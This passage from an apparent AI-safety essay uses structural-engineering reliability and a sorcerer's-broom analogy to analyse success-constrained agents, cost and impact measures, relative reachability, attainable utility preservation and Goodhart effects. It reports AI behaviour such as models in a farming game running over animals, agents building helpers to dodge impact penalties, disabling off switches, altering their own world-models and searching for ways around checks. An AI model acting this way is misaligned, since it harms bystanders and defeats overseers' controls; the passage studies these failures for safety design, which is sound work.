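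The committee treats a reliability index of 4.2 as the most common case. CEN's one-year index for homes and offices is 4.7, which permits about a tenth as many failures. So even among specialists, the choice of target failure probability is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

The table's pattern follows from minimizing the total of construction cost and expected harm. Suppose each unit of the beam's mean strength costs 1, so that raising the index by 1 costs 25. If a failure does harm H, the total is lowest when

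25 = H × φ(β)

where φ is the standard normal density. The left side is the cost of a little more safety, and the right side is the harm it prevents. An index of 3.8 is the best choice if H is about 86,000. If the harm were ten times as great, the best index would be 4.36, and if strength cost ten times as much, it would be 3.14.

This is the priced maximizer's calculation, but a committee can do it once for a whole class of structures and give designers the result as a required probability. Designers then don't need to put a price on a collapse, and the committee can set a lower requirement where safety is expensive. For example, strengthening a finished building usually costs far more than specifying a thicker beam in a new design. JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses reduced targets for existing structures in its background report on the codes.

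ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015) bases safety requirements on risk and socio-economics, whereas the previous edition based them on rules of thumb about efficiency. It defines the marginal cost of saving a life as the extra cost of saving one more person through additional safety measures. But ISO notes that not all national codes allow risk-based design.

This suggests that Mickey could use a price to choose the broom's requirement without giving the broom the price. He would have to revise the requirement himself when costs changed, as a code committee does.

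### Errors that the calculation leaves out

CEN warns that its probabilities are "only notional values" and need not match actual failure rates. One reason is that the distributions of loads and strengths don't include human error, such as an engineer misreading a drawing or a contractor leaving out bolts.

Suppose errors of this kind cause 1 structure in 1,000 to fail, in addition to the calculated 7 in 100,000. Raising the index from 3.8 to 4.3 would reduce the total failure rate by only about 6%, while a check that caught half the errors would reduce it by almost half. This is a good reason for CEN to recommend stricter checking as the consequences of failure get worse. For the highest class, CEN normally prefers measures like this to designing for loads 10% larger.

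The code also requires that an explosion, an impact or a human error not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. For example, a building that loses one column should not collapse entirely. Engineers usually don't know how likely a human error is, but they can meet this requirement without knowing.

The calculation also depends on the tails of the distributions, where data are scarce. CEN used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity" and acknowledges that extreme-value distributions would be more appropriate. Suppose the beam's load follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20.

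| | Normal load | Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| Load exceeded 1 time in 20 | 133 | 137 |
| Load exceeded 1 time in 10,000 | 174 | 235 |
| Probability of failure at a mean strength of 195 | 0.00007 | 0.0020 |
| Mean strength needed for 7 failures in 100,000 | 195 | 247 |

The two distributions are hard to tell apart in everyday loads, but the choice between them changes the probability of failure by a factor of about 28. Such choices matter even more for the submarine's one-in-a-billion target. Dubourg and colleagues had no data on the steel. They took its distributions from published recommendations and assumed how much the hull's shape would vary.

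A distributionally robust constraint would protect the beam against every possible shape of distribution, but the beam would need a mean strength of about 3,000. The profession instead relies on shared assumptions about the distributions, which allow much cheaper designs. If everyone uses the same distributions, the indices are comparable even when the probabilities are wrong, and a committee can set the target at an index that past structures with good records would have had. An engineer who switches to a different distribution also has to change the target, because the meaning of an index of 3.8 depends on the assumed distributions.

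### When the optimum is fragile

In early tests, thin shells buckled at loads quite different from the predicted ones. Dubourg and colleagues credit Warner Koiter's 1945 thesis with explaining that the difference came mostly from slight imperfections in the shells' shapes, supports and materials. Koiter's theory implies that, for some structures, the strength lost is proportional to the square root of the imperfection's size, so a dent one-hundredth the size still reduces strength by a tenth as much.

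Optimization can make this worse. Suppose a column would buckle as a whole at a load of 120, but its thin flanges would buckle at 100. The extra resistance to overall buckling is wasted because the flanges fail first, so an optimizer shifts material until both happen at 110. This raises the column's calculated capacity from 100 to 110, but the two kinds of buckling now occur at the same load and can trigger each other.

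*Mode Interaction in Structures* describes a column of this kind that the engineer Arnold van der Neut analyzed. Neither way of buckling was dangerous alone, but at some ratios of the two buckling loads, their interaction made the column sensitive to imperfections. Koiter later developed a general theory of such interactions for stiffened plates and shells, and a monograph by Thompson and Hunt covers buckling modes that coincide.

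In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) compressed five aluminum panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with software based on a simple linear theory of buckling. Every collapse showed significant interaction between buckling modes. One kind of collapse was violent and unpredictable, and it could occur even when the first buckling had pushed the panel in the opposite direction. Five panels are too few to establish how often this happens, and the abstract does not mention unoptimized panels for comparison.

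Engineers have tried to make the optimization account for imperfections. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) argues that constraining the buckling load doesn't control sensitivity to imperfections. It adds constraints on the structure's behavior just after buckling begins, which reduce this sensitivity. Dubourg and colleagues instead included the imperfections among the random variables, so a hull that is strong only when perfect gets a low reliability index.

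But designers still have to describe the imperfections. Dubourg and colleagues used the two wave patterns that were most critical for their initial design, and they note that a finer study would choose the patterns again as the design changes. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) shows that in a cylinder with a single dent described by two numbers, a small change in either number can switch the type of buckling and make the critical load jump. Limiting the size of dents may therefore not be enough, because their shape also matters.

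### What carries over to agents

Experience with optimized structures suggests that a minimum-cost plan will often be fragile in ways that an ordinary plan is not. The optimizer removes whatever the calculation treats as waste, and some of that waste was protecting against problems the calculation left out. For example, if the calculation leaves out leaks, the optimizer would remove a broom's two spare buckets. A program that adjusted five dimensions of a hull produced this kind of fragility, so it requires neither bad intent nor great intelligence.

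Designers of agents could also treat probabilities as engineers do, setting the threshold at the estimate good plans received in the past, even if that estimate is too high. Like any correction based on past results, this becomes less reliable when new tasks differ from old ones or when the agent starts choosing the cheapest plan that passes.

Independent checking also carries over, and so does making the checks stricter when failure would do more harm. Another requirement that carries over is that one error should not make the whole system fail. For an agent, this could mean limiting what it can damage if its plan goes wrong.

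Structural engineers have a long record of similar cases to draw on, and this mostly does not carry over to capable agents. A new office building resembles thousands of others, with familiar materials and a short list of known ways to fail, but an agent may produce a plan unlike any that people have tried. Engineers can also make a building more certain to stand by adding steel, which is harmless, whereas an agent may make its plan more certain to succeed in ways that do harm, such as flooding a workshop.

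The biggest difference is that a beam's design is settled before the beam is in place, while an agent can keep looking for lower-cost plans, including ways around the checks, for as long as it runs. The hull's optimizer could also exploit an omission in the checks, but only by changing five dimensions within limits that engineers had set, and they could inspect the result before anyone cut any steel.

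## What should count as cost, and how can it be measured?

The engineers who designed the submarine hull minimized its weight. Weight was a sensible cost because a scale can measure it and their optimizer could reduce it only by removing steel. A broom that minimizes effort can lower its measured effort in many more ways, including some that flood the workshop.

### Costs that a meter can read

The simplest costs are quantities that someone can read off a meter, a clock or a bill.

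| Cost | How to calculate it | What it restrains | A harmful plan that scores as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or fuel | Power × time, added up over the agent's machines | Heavy machinery, long journeys | Opening the gate of a reservoir, so that gravity does the work |
| Time | Finish minus start | Endless rechecking | Running every pump in town for one minute |
| Money | Price × quantity, added up over purchases | Use of anything that its owner sells | Taking the neighbor's water without paying |
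| Computation | Number of processor operations, or of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) | Long searches, elaborate plans | Running the first script that works without checking what it deletes |
| Number of actions | Count of commands | The endless series of buckets | One command that opens every valve |

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which avoiding harm costs fuel. A language model drives two tractors that bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it at no extra fuel cost or swerve. About 22% of swerves cost no extra fuel, 73% cost 2 units, and 5% cost 4 or more. Hitting a rock costs 10 units and dents the tractor. Each tractor starts with enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

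An agent that had to bring in the harvest at the lowest fuel cost would drive over the animal whenever swerving increased that cost, which is about 78% of the time. In the other cases, it would have no reason to prefer either option.

The nine models in the study were told to deliver crops, with no instruction to minimize fuel. Hitting rocks lost fuel, and all nine avoided them almost perfectly. Their treatment of the animals depended heavily on the model and the wording. In half of the shifts, the instructions added that the game would also score their morality, and kill rates ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Without that instruction, every model drove over at least 84% of the animals.

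If the game counted each dead animal as 3 units of fuel used, an agent that minimizes fuel would swerve about 95% of the time. This works well for animals, but only if someone thinks to include them in the penalty.

Penalizing computation can discourage careful thought, which uses computation too. When Brazilek and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning, kill rates rose sharply. An agent trying to save tokens may skip the reasoning that would have led it to swerve.

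### Departure from a default policy

A designer can also charge the agent for behaving unusually. This requires a default policy π₀, perhaps based on what human apprentices do. Relative entropy measures how far the agent's policy π departs from it:

D = Σ π(plan) × ln[π(plan) / π₀(plan)]

The agent's departure from the default is zero if it chooses each plan as often as the default does, and infinite if it ever uses a plan that the default never uses. Counting this departure as a cost discourages strange plans, including those that nobody thought to prohibit.

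Suppose each plan is either certain to fill the cauldron or certain not to, and the default fills it half the time. The smallest departure from the default that reaches a 0.95 probability of success makes every successful plan 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely. If apprentices flood the workshop on one morning in a thousand, the broom floods it on about two in a thousand.

The protection fails when the default almost never accomplishes the task. Suppose apprentices never fill the cauldron on purpose, but on one morning in a thousand a clumsy one breaks a pipe and the water fills the cauldron. The smallest departure from the default that fills the cauldron with probability 0.95 is then to break the pipe on 95% of mornings.

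*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a related soft constraint, which keeps an agent close to the policies that look best before it receives its imperfect reward function. The paper shows that the agent can use this reward to do better than those policies if the constraint is strong enough, but the designer still has to find the right strength.

### Distance from a world without the agent

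Impact measures are meant to cover harms that nobody has listed, by counting how much the agent changes the world beyond its task. The hope is that "change little" is a simpler instruction than "do no harm". One reason to think so, given in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), is that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which the AI is on (X) with the world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on (¬X). To give the second world some probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They describe each world by a list of values V, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions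 of impact is

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose the list contains only one variable, whether the workshop floor is wet, and that without the broom it is wet on 2% of mornings. A careful broom that raises this to 3% has an impact of 0.01. A broom that always floods the workshop has an impact of 0.98, and so does one that always floods the whole valley, because the list covers nothing outside the workshop. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the list to include millions or even billions of variables. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself.

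Their agent maximizes u − μR, where u is a bounded score for the task and μ is the weight on the impact R. If u is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this agent is a priced maximizer whose cost is impact and whose price is 1/μ. A designer could start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

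A success-constrained agent minimizes R among the plans that are likely enough to succeed, so it needs no μ. But it can't give up when all of those plans have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that any useful act may have a large impact, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy.

### When every plan scores the same

Every action moves some particles, which move others, so each plan eventually changes almost everything within its reach. If the broom counts the things it affects, carrying one bucket and flooding the valley both get the maximum score. Relative entropy has the same problem when it is applied to whole worlds instead of policies. Armstrong and Levinstein show that the distance is infinite whatever the AI does, because the AI is on in one world and off in the other.

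Once the measure saturates in this way, all the acceptable plans get the same score, and a success-constrained agent becomes a threshold satisficer that may choose E as readily as C. This may not show up in tests, because a weak agent with a simple model of the world predicts few effects from each action, and its scores look sensible. The scores become identical only when the agent understands enough physics to predict how far its effects spread.

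Chaotic processes such as weather cause similar trouble, because small differences grow quickly. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, which is part of why the voter chooses Alice, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, so they count only changes that the AI could have predicted. A careless version of this rule would let a broom poison the well because the broom couldn't predict who would drink from it.

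A measure can also register differences and still rank plans badly. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI slightly unbalances the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human counts as a much smaller impact. They conclude that an impact measure has to reflect what people care about. This weakens the original hope, though the designer may still not need a complete description of people's values.

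### Putting the world back, or holding it still

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate an impact measure into a baseline world for comparison and a way of measuring distance from it. They show that different baselines cause different kinds of bad behavior.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Bad behavior | Example |
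|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | Preventing changes by others | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | Undoing its own good work | Rescuing a vase from a belt, then putting it back so that it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring harm that a pause would also cause | Spilling coffee in a car that would crash if the agent stopped steering |

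If cost is measured as change from the starting state, the broom has a reason to stop Mickey from drinking the water, and a more powerful agent has a reason to freeze everything in place. An inaction baseline instead compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so changes that would have happened anyway don't count. But a very capable agent might still force the world to match its prediction of what would have happened without it.

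The inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to offset its effects. If success means a full cauldron at 1 pm, a broom with this baseline can fill the cauldron and then empty it once 1 pm has passed. Similarly, an agent that cures a disease could kill people to restore the old death rate. Exempting all the consequences of success would prevent this, but then a cauldron that refills itself forever could flood the workshop without adding to the cost.

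Some offsetting is useful, though. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, on a scale where 0 means the bad behavior and 1 the best possible result. In the sushi test, agents using their main measures with the starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase test, agents using discounted versions of their own measure with the inaction baseline scored 0, while the agent with no penalty scored 0.98. So a badly chosen impact measure was worse than having no measure. With the stepwise baseline, every measure did well in both tests.

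Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road. One alternative is handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 blog post by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always lets a human decide as the baseline. Kosoy's baseline is for judging performance, but a measure of impact could use it too. It would be a sensible baseline for the car as long as the person was ready to drive.

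Another problem arises when two agents have the same task. Suppose Mickey enchants two brooms, and either would flood the workshop on its own. Each broom calculates that the flood would happen without it, so each records an impact of zero. A single broom could create the same situation by building a backup. Comparing the outcome with a world in which both brooms are off would count the flood properly. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they say this only patches one problem and doesn't guarantee that there won't be others.

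### Keeping options open

Instead of counting changes, Krakovna and colleagues measure how many states of the world the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The impact of being in state s instead of baseline state s′ is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

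impact = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

They call this relative reachability. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. In a third test, an agent could push a box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The older measure scored 0 with every baseline, and relative reachability scored close to 1.

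Relative reachability can still saturate. Suppose there are 100 vases and γ is 1. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the agent can reach, so breaking one has an impact of 0.5 and breaking ten has an impact of 0.999. Breaking the other ninety then adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which would require learning what people value.

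With γ at 1, harm that the agent can reverse also has zero cost. For example, a broom could lock Mickey in the cellar for the morning at zero cost if it kept the key and could let him out.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that may have nothing to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a. The agent maximizes

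reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 on each if it did nothing. After some action, it could achieve 10, 4 and 12. The absolute changes add up to 8, so the scaled impact is 8 / 30, or about 0.27. The increase from 10 to 12 counts because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues want to penalize that.

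The method was tested in five grid worlds, including ones with a crate, a vase and an off switch. With a perfect model for looking ahead, it got the best outcome in all five. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed both the off-switch and vase tests. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that damage tends to affect many goals at once. But when λ was above 1, the agent never reached its own goal, because doing so ended the episode and made all other goals unreachable.

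*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods protect the agent's options rather than those of the people it affects. The two sets of options often overlap in a grid world, but an agent in a workshop can get by without many things that Mickey needs. Exact relative reachability is also too hard to compute for anything more complex than a grid world.

### A version for language models

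Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner's method to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which are usually smaller models that score each proposed action. The penalty is

Σ |score of the action − score of a cautious default|

with one term per overseer. The weight on this penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, much as Patil and colleagues adjusted their robot's penalty for failure, until the rate of harm settles near a target. Overman and Bayati fix the permitted rate of harm and let the agent pursue its task within it, whereas a success-constrained agent fixes the probability of success.

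In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long solution to each of 300 programming problems. About half of the long solutions contained a deliberate security flaw. The overseers were ten calls to a smaller model, and the short solution was the default.

| | Solutions chosen with a flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
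| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the long solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws followed the target closely, but the benefit was small. With a target of 5%, the method solved about 7 more problems than the short solutions did and let through 15 flawed solutions. The penalty also applies to any difference from the default, so a solution that the overseers consider better is penalized as much as one they consider worse by the same amount. The short solutions were safe by construction, so the experiment doesn't show that doing less is safer in general.

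The method did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% without any loss of reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a failure, which is too late if the first one destroys the workshop.

### Effort by someone else

Suppose filling the cauldron takes ten trips at a cost of 1 each, and building a second broom costs 2. A broom that minimizes its own effort builds the helper and records a cost of 2, although the two brooms' total cost is 12. Persuading a visitor to carry the water might cost the broom even less. Minimizing only the agent's own effort therefore favors delegation, even when the helper is no more efficient.

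Coding agents already delegate for good reasons, such as keeping long output from reaching the main agent. The programmer Simon Willison describes a helper agent that runs a large set of tests and reports only the failures. A cost measure that counted only the main agent's tokens would leave out the tokens the helper used.

Helpers can also pass costs on to people outside the arrangement. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favors, some of which harm an absent team. Among favors designed as traps, a penalty for this harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also made the agents less helpful, lowering the rate at which they granted favors from 77.5% to 70.5%.

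Impact measures that depend on the agent's own abilities have the same gap. Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that wants to press a blue button, with a penalty for any increase in its ability to press a red one. The short route passes close to the red button, so the robot should take the long way around. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends it down the short route. The penalty stays at zero, because the first robot is no closer to the red button than before.

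The stepwise baseline allows an even simpler trick. The robot programs its helper to wait two turns and then act without restriction. From then on the robot does nothing, which always has a penalty of zero.

The obvious fix is to also count what the helper could do, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong compares a robot that can only go straight with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither can turn toward the button, and it is hard to say why a measure should count what the robot "could" do but not what the boulder "could" do.

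Several accounting rules could help:

- **Charge the agent for everything its helpers use.** This works for tools and copies with their own meters, and for hired people who send a bill. It misses unpaid work, such as that of the visitor.
- **Measure the world and ignore who changed it.** Naiff and Goel note that Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables does this, so building a helper offers no escape.
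- **Keep helpers under the agent's control.** In Armstrong's example, a helper that obeys orders does count, because the robot could order it to press the red button. The designer would have to stop the robot from giving up that control.

Measuring cost over the whole world brings back the problem of the frozen workshop, because an agent penalized for everyone's effects has a reason to stop other people from acting. But if the agent is penalized only for its own effects, it has a reason to get other people to do harmful things for it. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier post by Turner, describes this dilemma.

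### Units, weights and measurement

When there is a single cost measure, changing its units multiplies every option's cost by the same factor. This can change what a priced maximizer chooses, but not what a success-constrained agent chooses. Units also matter when a designer wants to cap impact at a fixed amount. In a post, Turner suggests measuring impact in multiples of what it takes to make one paperclip, which is a small and familiar unit.

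With two costs, the designer has to decide how they compare. Suppose carrying water takes 20 units of effort and causes 1 unit of disturbance, while diverting the stream takes 1 unit of effort and causes 50 of disturbance. If a unit of disturbance counts as w units of effort, the broom carries the water only if

20 + w < 1 + 50w

which means that w must be above about 0.39. A designer who cares mainly about disturbance can avoid choosing w by ranking the costs. The broom would find the lowest possible disturbance, allow itself 10% more than that, and minimize effort within this slack. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work that gives the task priority and reduces side effects within a slack. It reverses the order itself, putting a limit on harm to others before the agent's own objective.

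The designer also has to choose between expected and worst-case cost. Suppose a careful plan always costs 3, while a quick one costs 1 on 99 mornings out of 100 and 101 on the other. The quick plan has an expected cost of 2, so it is better on average. It is also better on the 99% quantile that the Ceres mission used, and worse only in the worst case. But minimizing the worst case works badly for impact, because almost any plan could end in a flood through some chain of accidents, and then all the plans tie again. Minimizing expected impact has a different problem if the measure has no upper limit, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous impact could dominate the total. The broom would then keep working to reduce that chance, much as it kept pouring to reduce its doubts about the cauldron.

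Someone other than the agent can measure fuel, time, money and tokens. Software tools can also help by reporting the effects of the agent's actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a tool's interface should state what effects each command has. It also cites Li's finding that frontier agents repeated a data-changing command in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A count of actions gives a second payment the same weight as a second check of the time, but the effects a tool reports can be used to distinguish them.

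Impact is much harder to measure from outside, because it has to be compared with a world that never happened. Armstrong and Levinstein leave this calculation to the AI, and worry about what would happen if the AI changed the part of itself that estimates probabilities. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent has an incentive to alter its own model of the world so that its plans appear to have little impact. Separate overseers like Overman and Bayati's remove the agent's direct control over the score, but they may not understand a stronger agent's plan well enough to predict its effects.

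## Does minimizing cost bring back extreme behavior?

Mickey's original broom flooded the workshop because it kept trying to make success slightly more likely. The success-constrained broom stops doing this once the probability reaches 0.95, and tries to make its cost slightly lower instead. There are good reasons to expect that minimizing cost will lead to ordinary behavior, but also good reasons to expect something as strange as the flood.

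### Why minimizing cost might be safe

Once its plan reaches the required probability, a success-constrained agent has no reason to add the extra water, sensors and guards that a success maximizer would add. It also can't save very much, because if cost can't fall below zero and plan C costs 3, no other plan can save more than 3 over C. Large-scale action normally takes a lot of energy, money and time, so the rule discards most extreme plans because of their cost. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that penalizing impact would also rule out such plans.

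A lower limit on cost doesn't by itself end the search for improvements. The original broom's score could never exceed 1, yet the broom kept creeping toward it. A cost-minimizing broom could likewise go from a cost of 3 to 2.9, 2.89 and 2.889. The reductions end because finding savings usually adds to the cost. If surveying the path to the well would add 0.2 to the cost and save 0.5, the broom does the survey. If a second survey would add 0.2 and save only 0.1, it stops. The success maximizer never makes this comparison, because effort doesn't count against its score.

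This argument assumes that the cost measure includes the work of finding savings. In the formal problem, the agent picks the lowest-cost policy of all, and comparing policies adds nothing to the cost.

A chance constraint also removes a danger that a modest target can leave in place. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI that should make 15 widgets, which an efficient but ordinary factory can do. Let v be the number it makes, and suppose it maximizes the expected value of −(v − 15)². Then

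E[−(v − 15)²] = −(variance of v) − (mean of v − 15)²

The AI can bring the last term to zero by doing its job. But the variance term rewards it for making production ever more predictable, so it might build excess capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere.

Suppose the AI instead has to make between 13 and 17 widgets with probability 0.95, at the lowest cost. If production is normally distributed around 15, a standard deviation of about 1.02 meets the requirement. Controlling its suppliers more tightly to reduce the standard deviation further would only add to the cost.

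*Framework for a Hypercapable World* grants that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favor acquiring resources and protecting themselves. It argues that such goals result from choices about design and tasks, and that high capability doesn't require them. Requiring a set probability of success is one such choice. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* reports Drexler's claim that strong optimization may make a system safer by constraining its structure and behavior. For example, a broom that must minimize its energy use would not spend energy on tasks it wasn't given.

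### Why the search might still go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Mild optimization* that low impact is different from mild optimization. Suppose someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. A low-impact AI paints the car while changing as little else as possible, but it still tries as hard as it can, and might search through bizarre plans to improve "the twentieth decimal place of the impact". If the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, such a search is likely to find it. A mildly optimizing AI paints the car and stops, because it isn't trying very hard at anything. Yudkowsky wants both properties, so that the AI gets its impact fairly low and treats that as good enough.

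The success-constrained agent is mild about success but not about cost.

Arbital's *Low impact* discusses an AI that has to cure cancer with minimum impact, which is the success-constrained problem with impact as the cost. Some of the failures it lists, such as holding the world still, come from particular impact measures, but others are general. The plan that minimizes a simple measure may be one that no person would choose, and the AI can consider more plans than its designers can check. If they prohibit a plan they dislike, the next best plan is often a close variant that the prohibition doesn't cover, which the entry calls the nearest unblocked neighbor.

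In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell warns that optimizers often push variables left out of the objective to extremes, and he compares the result to the wishes of King Midas. Minimizing cost can have this effect. Suppose the cauldron holds 10 units of water. The broom uses 0.3 units of effort to carry each unit of water from the well, or 0.2 to let it in from a stream. Each unit from the stream does 5 units of harm to a neighbor's garden, but the cost measure includes only effort. The broom therefore takes all 10 units from the stream, saving just 1 unit of effort while doing 50 units of harm.

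The garden takes as much damage as this task can cause, as Russell would expect. But the broom stops at 10 units, because letting in more water would add to its cost. A success maximizer might have let in the whole stream.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post that disputes Russell's claim, argues that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Without that knowledge, an intelligent agent would first learn more, and would prefer states it can reverse. Commenters objected that learning can itself become extreme, for instance if the agent uses a large share of Earth's resources to build a telescope. That objection is weaker against a success-constrained agent that can already use plan C, because more information can reduce its cost by at most 3. But caution doesn't protect the garden, because a cautious agent avoids mistakes that would hurt its own objective,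 which doesn't include the garden.

### Adding plan F

We can add the stream to the menu as a single plan, F, which replaces the earlier million-unit plan of that name. F succeeds with probability 0.96 and has a recorded cost of 2, but it also does 50 units of harm that the measure doesn't count, so its intended cost is 52. In the table, we assume that the other plans' recorded costs are accurate.

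| Agent | Choice without F | Choice with F | Intended cost with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success maximizer | E | E | 1,000 |
| Priced maximizer, price of 100 | C | F | 52 |
| Threshold satisficer, p = 0.95 | C, D or E | C, D, E or F | 3 to 1,000 |
| Success-constrained agent, p = 0.95 | C | F | 52 |

At a price of 100, F has a net value of 96 − 2 = 94, and C has 95 − 3 = 92. The priced maximizer takes F at any price between 6.25 and about 267. F is more likely to succeed than C and has a lower recorded cost, so any agent that compares plans only on these two measures will prefer F. Plan F is therefore a problem for cost measures in general, and pricing success instead of requiring it doesn't help.

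The success maximizer avoids F only by choosing something much worse. On this menu, minimizing cost cuts the damage from 1,000 to 52, a large improvement, but Mickey could have limited it to 3.

The figure of 50 for harm is invented, but the agent's choice doesn't depend on it. If diverting the stream drowned a village and did 50,000 units of harm, the broom would still divert it to save 1 unit of cost.

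However, the measure can prevent this even if it is badly wrong about the size of a large harm, as long as it doesn't miss the harm almost entirely. F stops being the lowest-cost acceptable plan once the measure includes just over 2% of its harm, because its recorded cost then rises above 3. For the drowned village, just over 0.002% is enough.

### How much pressure the search puts on the measure

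Suppose recorded cost equals intended cost plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If the broom considers several plans with the same intended cost, it picks the one whose cost the measure understates most. For n plans, the most favorable error averages

n ∫ z Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z) dz

standard deviations, where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This is a case of the formula in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For 10 plans it gives 1.54, which matches a table from the University of Washington. For 1,000 plans it gives 3.24, and for a million about 4.86. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a shortcut, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), which gives 3.22 for 1,000 plans.

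So considering a hundred times as many plans roughly doubles the error. If every plan has a true cost of 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a broom that considers 1,000 plans will choose one with an estimated cost of about 3.4. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it only makes the estimate too low. The choice is no worse, because the other plans would also have cost 5.

If the plans differ in intended cost, searching for the lowest recorded cost also helps find a plan with a lower intended cost. Suppose intended costs and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. Among 1,000 plans, the lowest recorded cost is then about 4.6 below average, and about half of that difference comes from a lower intended cost.

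Searching does damage when the cheap plans tend to be the harmful ones. Suppose recorded cost is effort alone, intended cost is effort plus harm, and each unit of effort saved brings an extra 1.5 units of harm on average. With a standard deviation of 1 for effort, the averages are:

| Plans considered | Effort saved | Harm added | Rise in intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
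| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 7.29 | 2.43 |

If each unit saved brought less than 1 unit of harm, a wider search would lower the intended cost instead. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a related result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the measure higher keeps improving the goal. The measure becomes less informative about differences among the top-scoring options, but those options are still good, so the paper calls this the benign case.

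A cost measure that leaves out a whole category of harm can easily produce enormous errors, which normal distributions almost never do. Suppose the chance that the measure understates a plan's cost by more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest understatement then averages about 5.7 among 10 plans and about 56 among 1,000, a tenfold increase where normal errors would only double.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much the shape of the errors matters. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, it studies agents that maximize a measure of something good. Minimizing a recorded cost is the same problem with the sign reversed.

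| Errors in the cost measure | Plans with extremely low recorded cost |
|---|---|
| Light-tailed (such as normal) and unrelated to intended cost | Have very low intended cost too |
| Heavy-tailed and unrelated, with intended cost much less so | Have about average intended cost |
| Heavy-tailed and largest for the worst plans | Have close to the highest possible intended cost |

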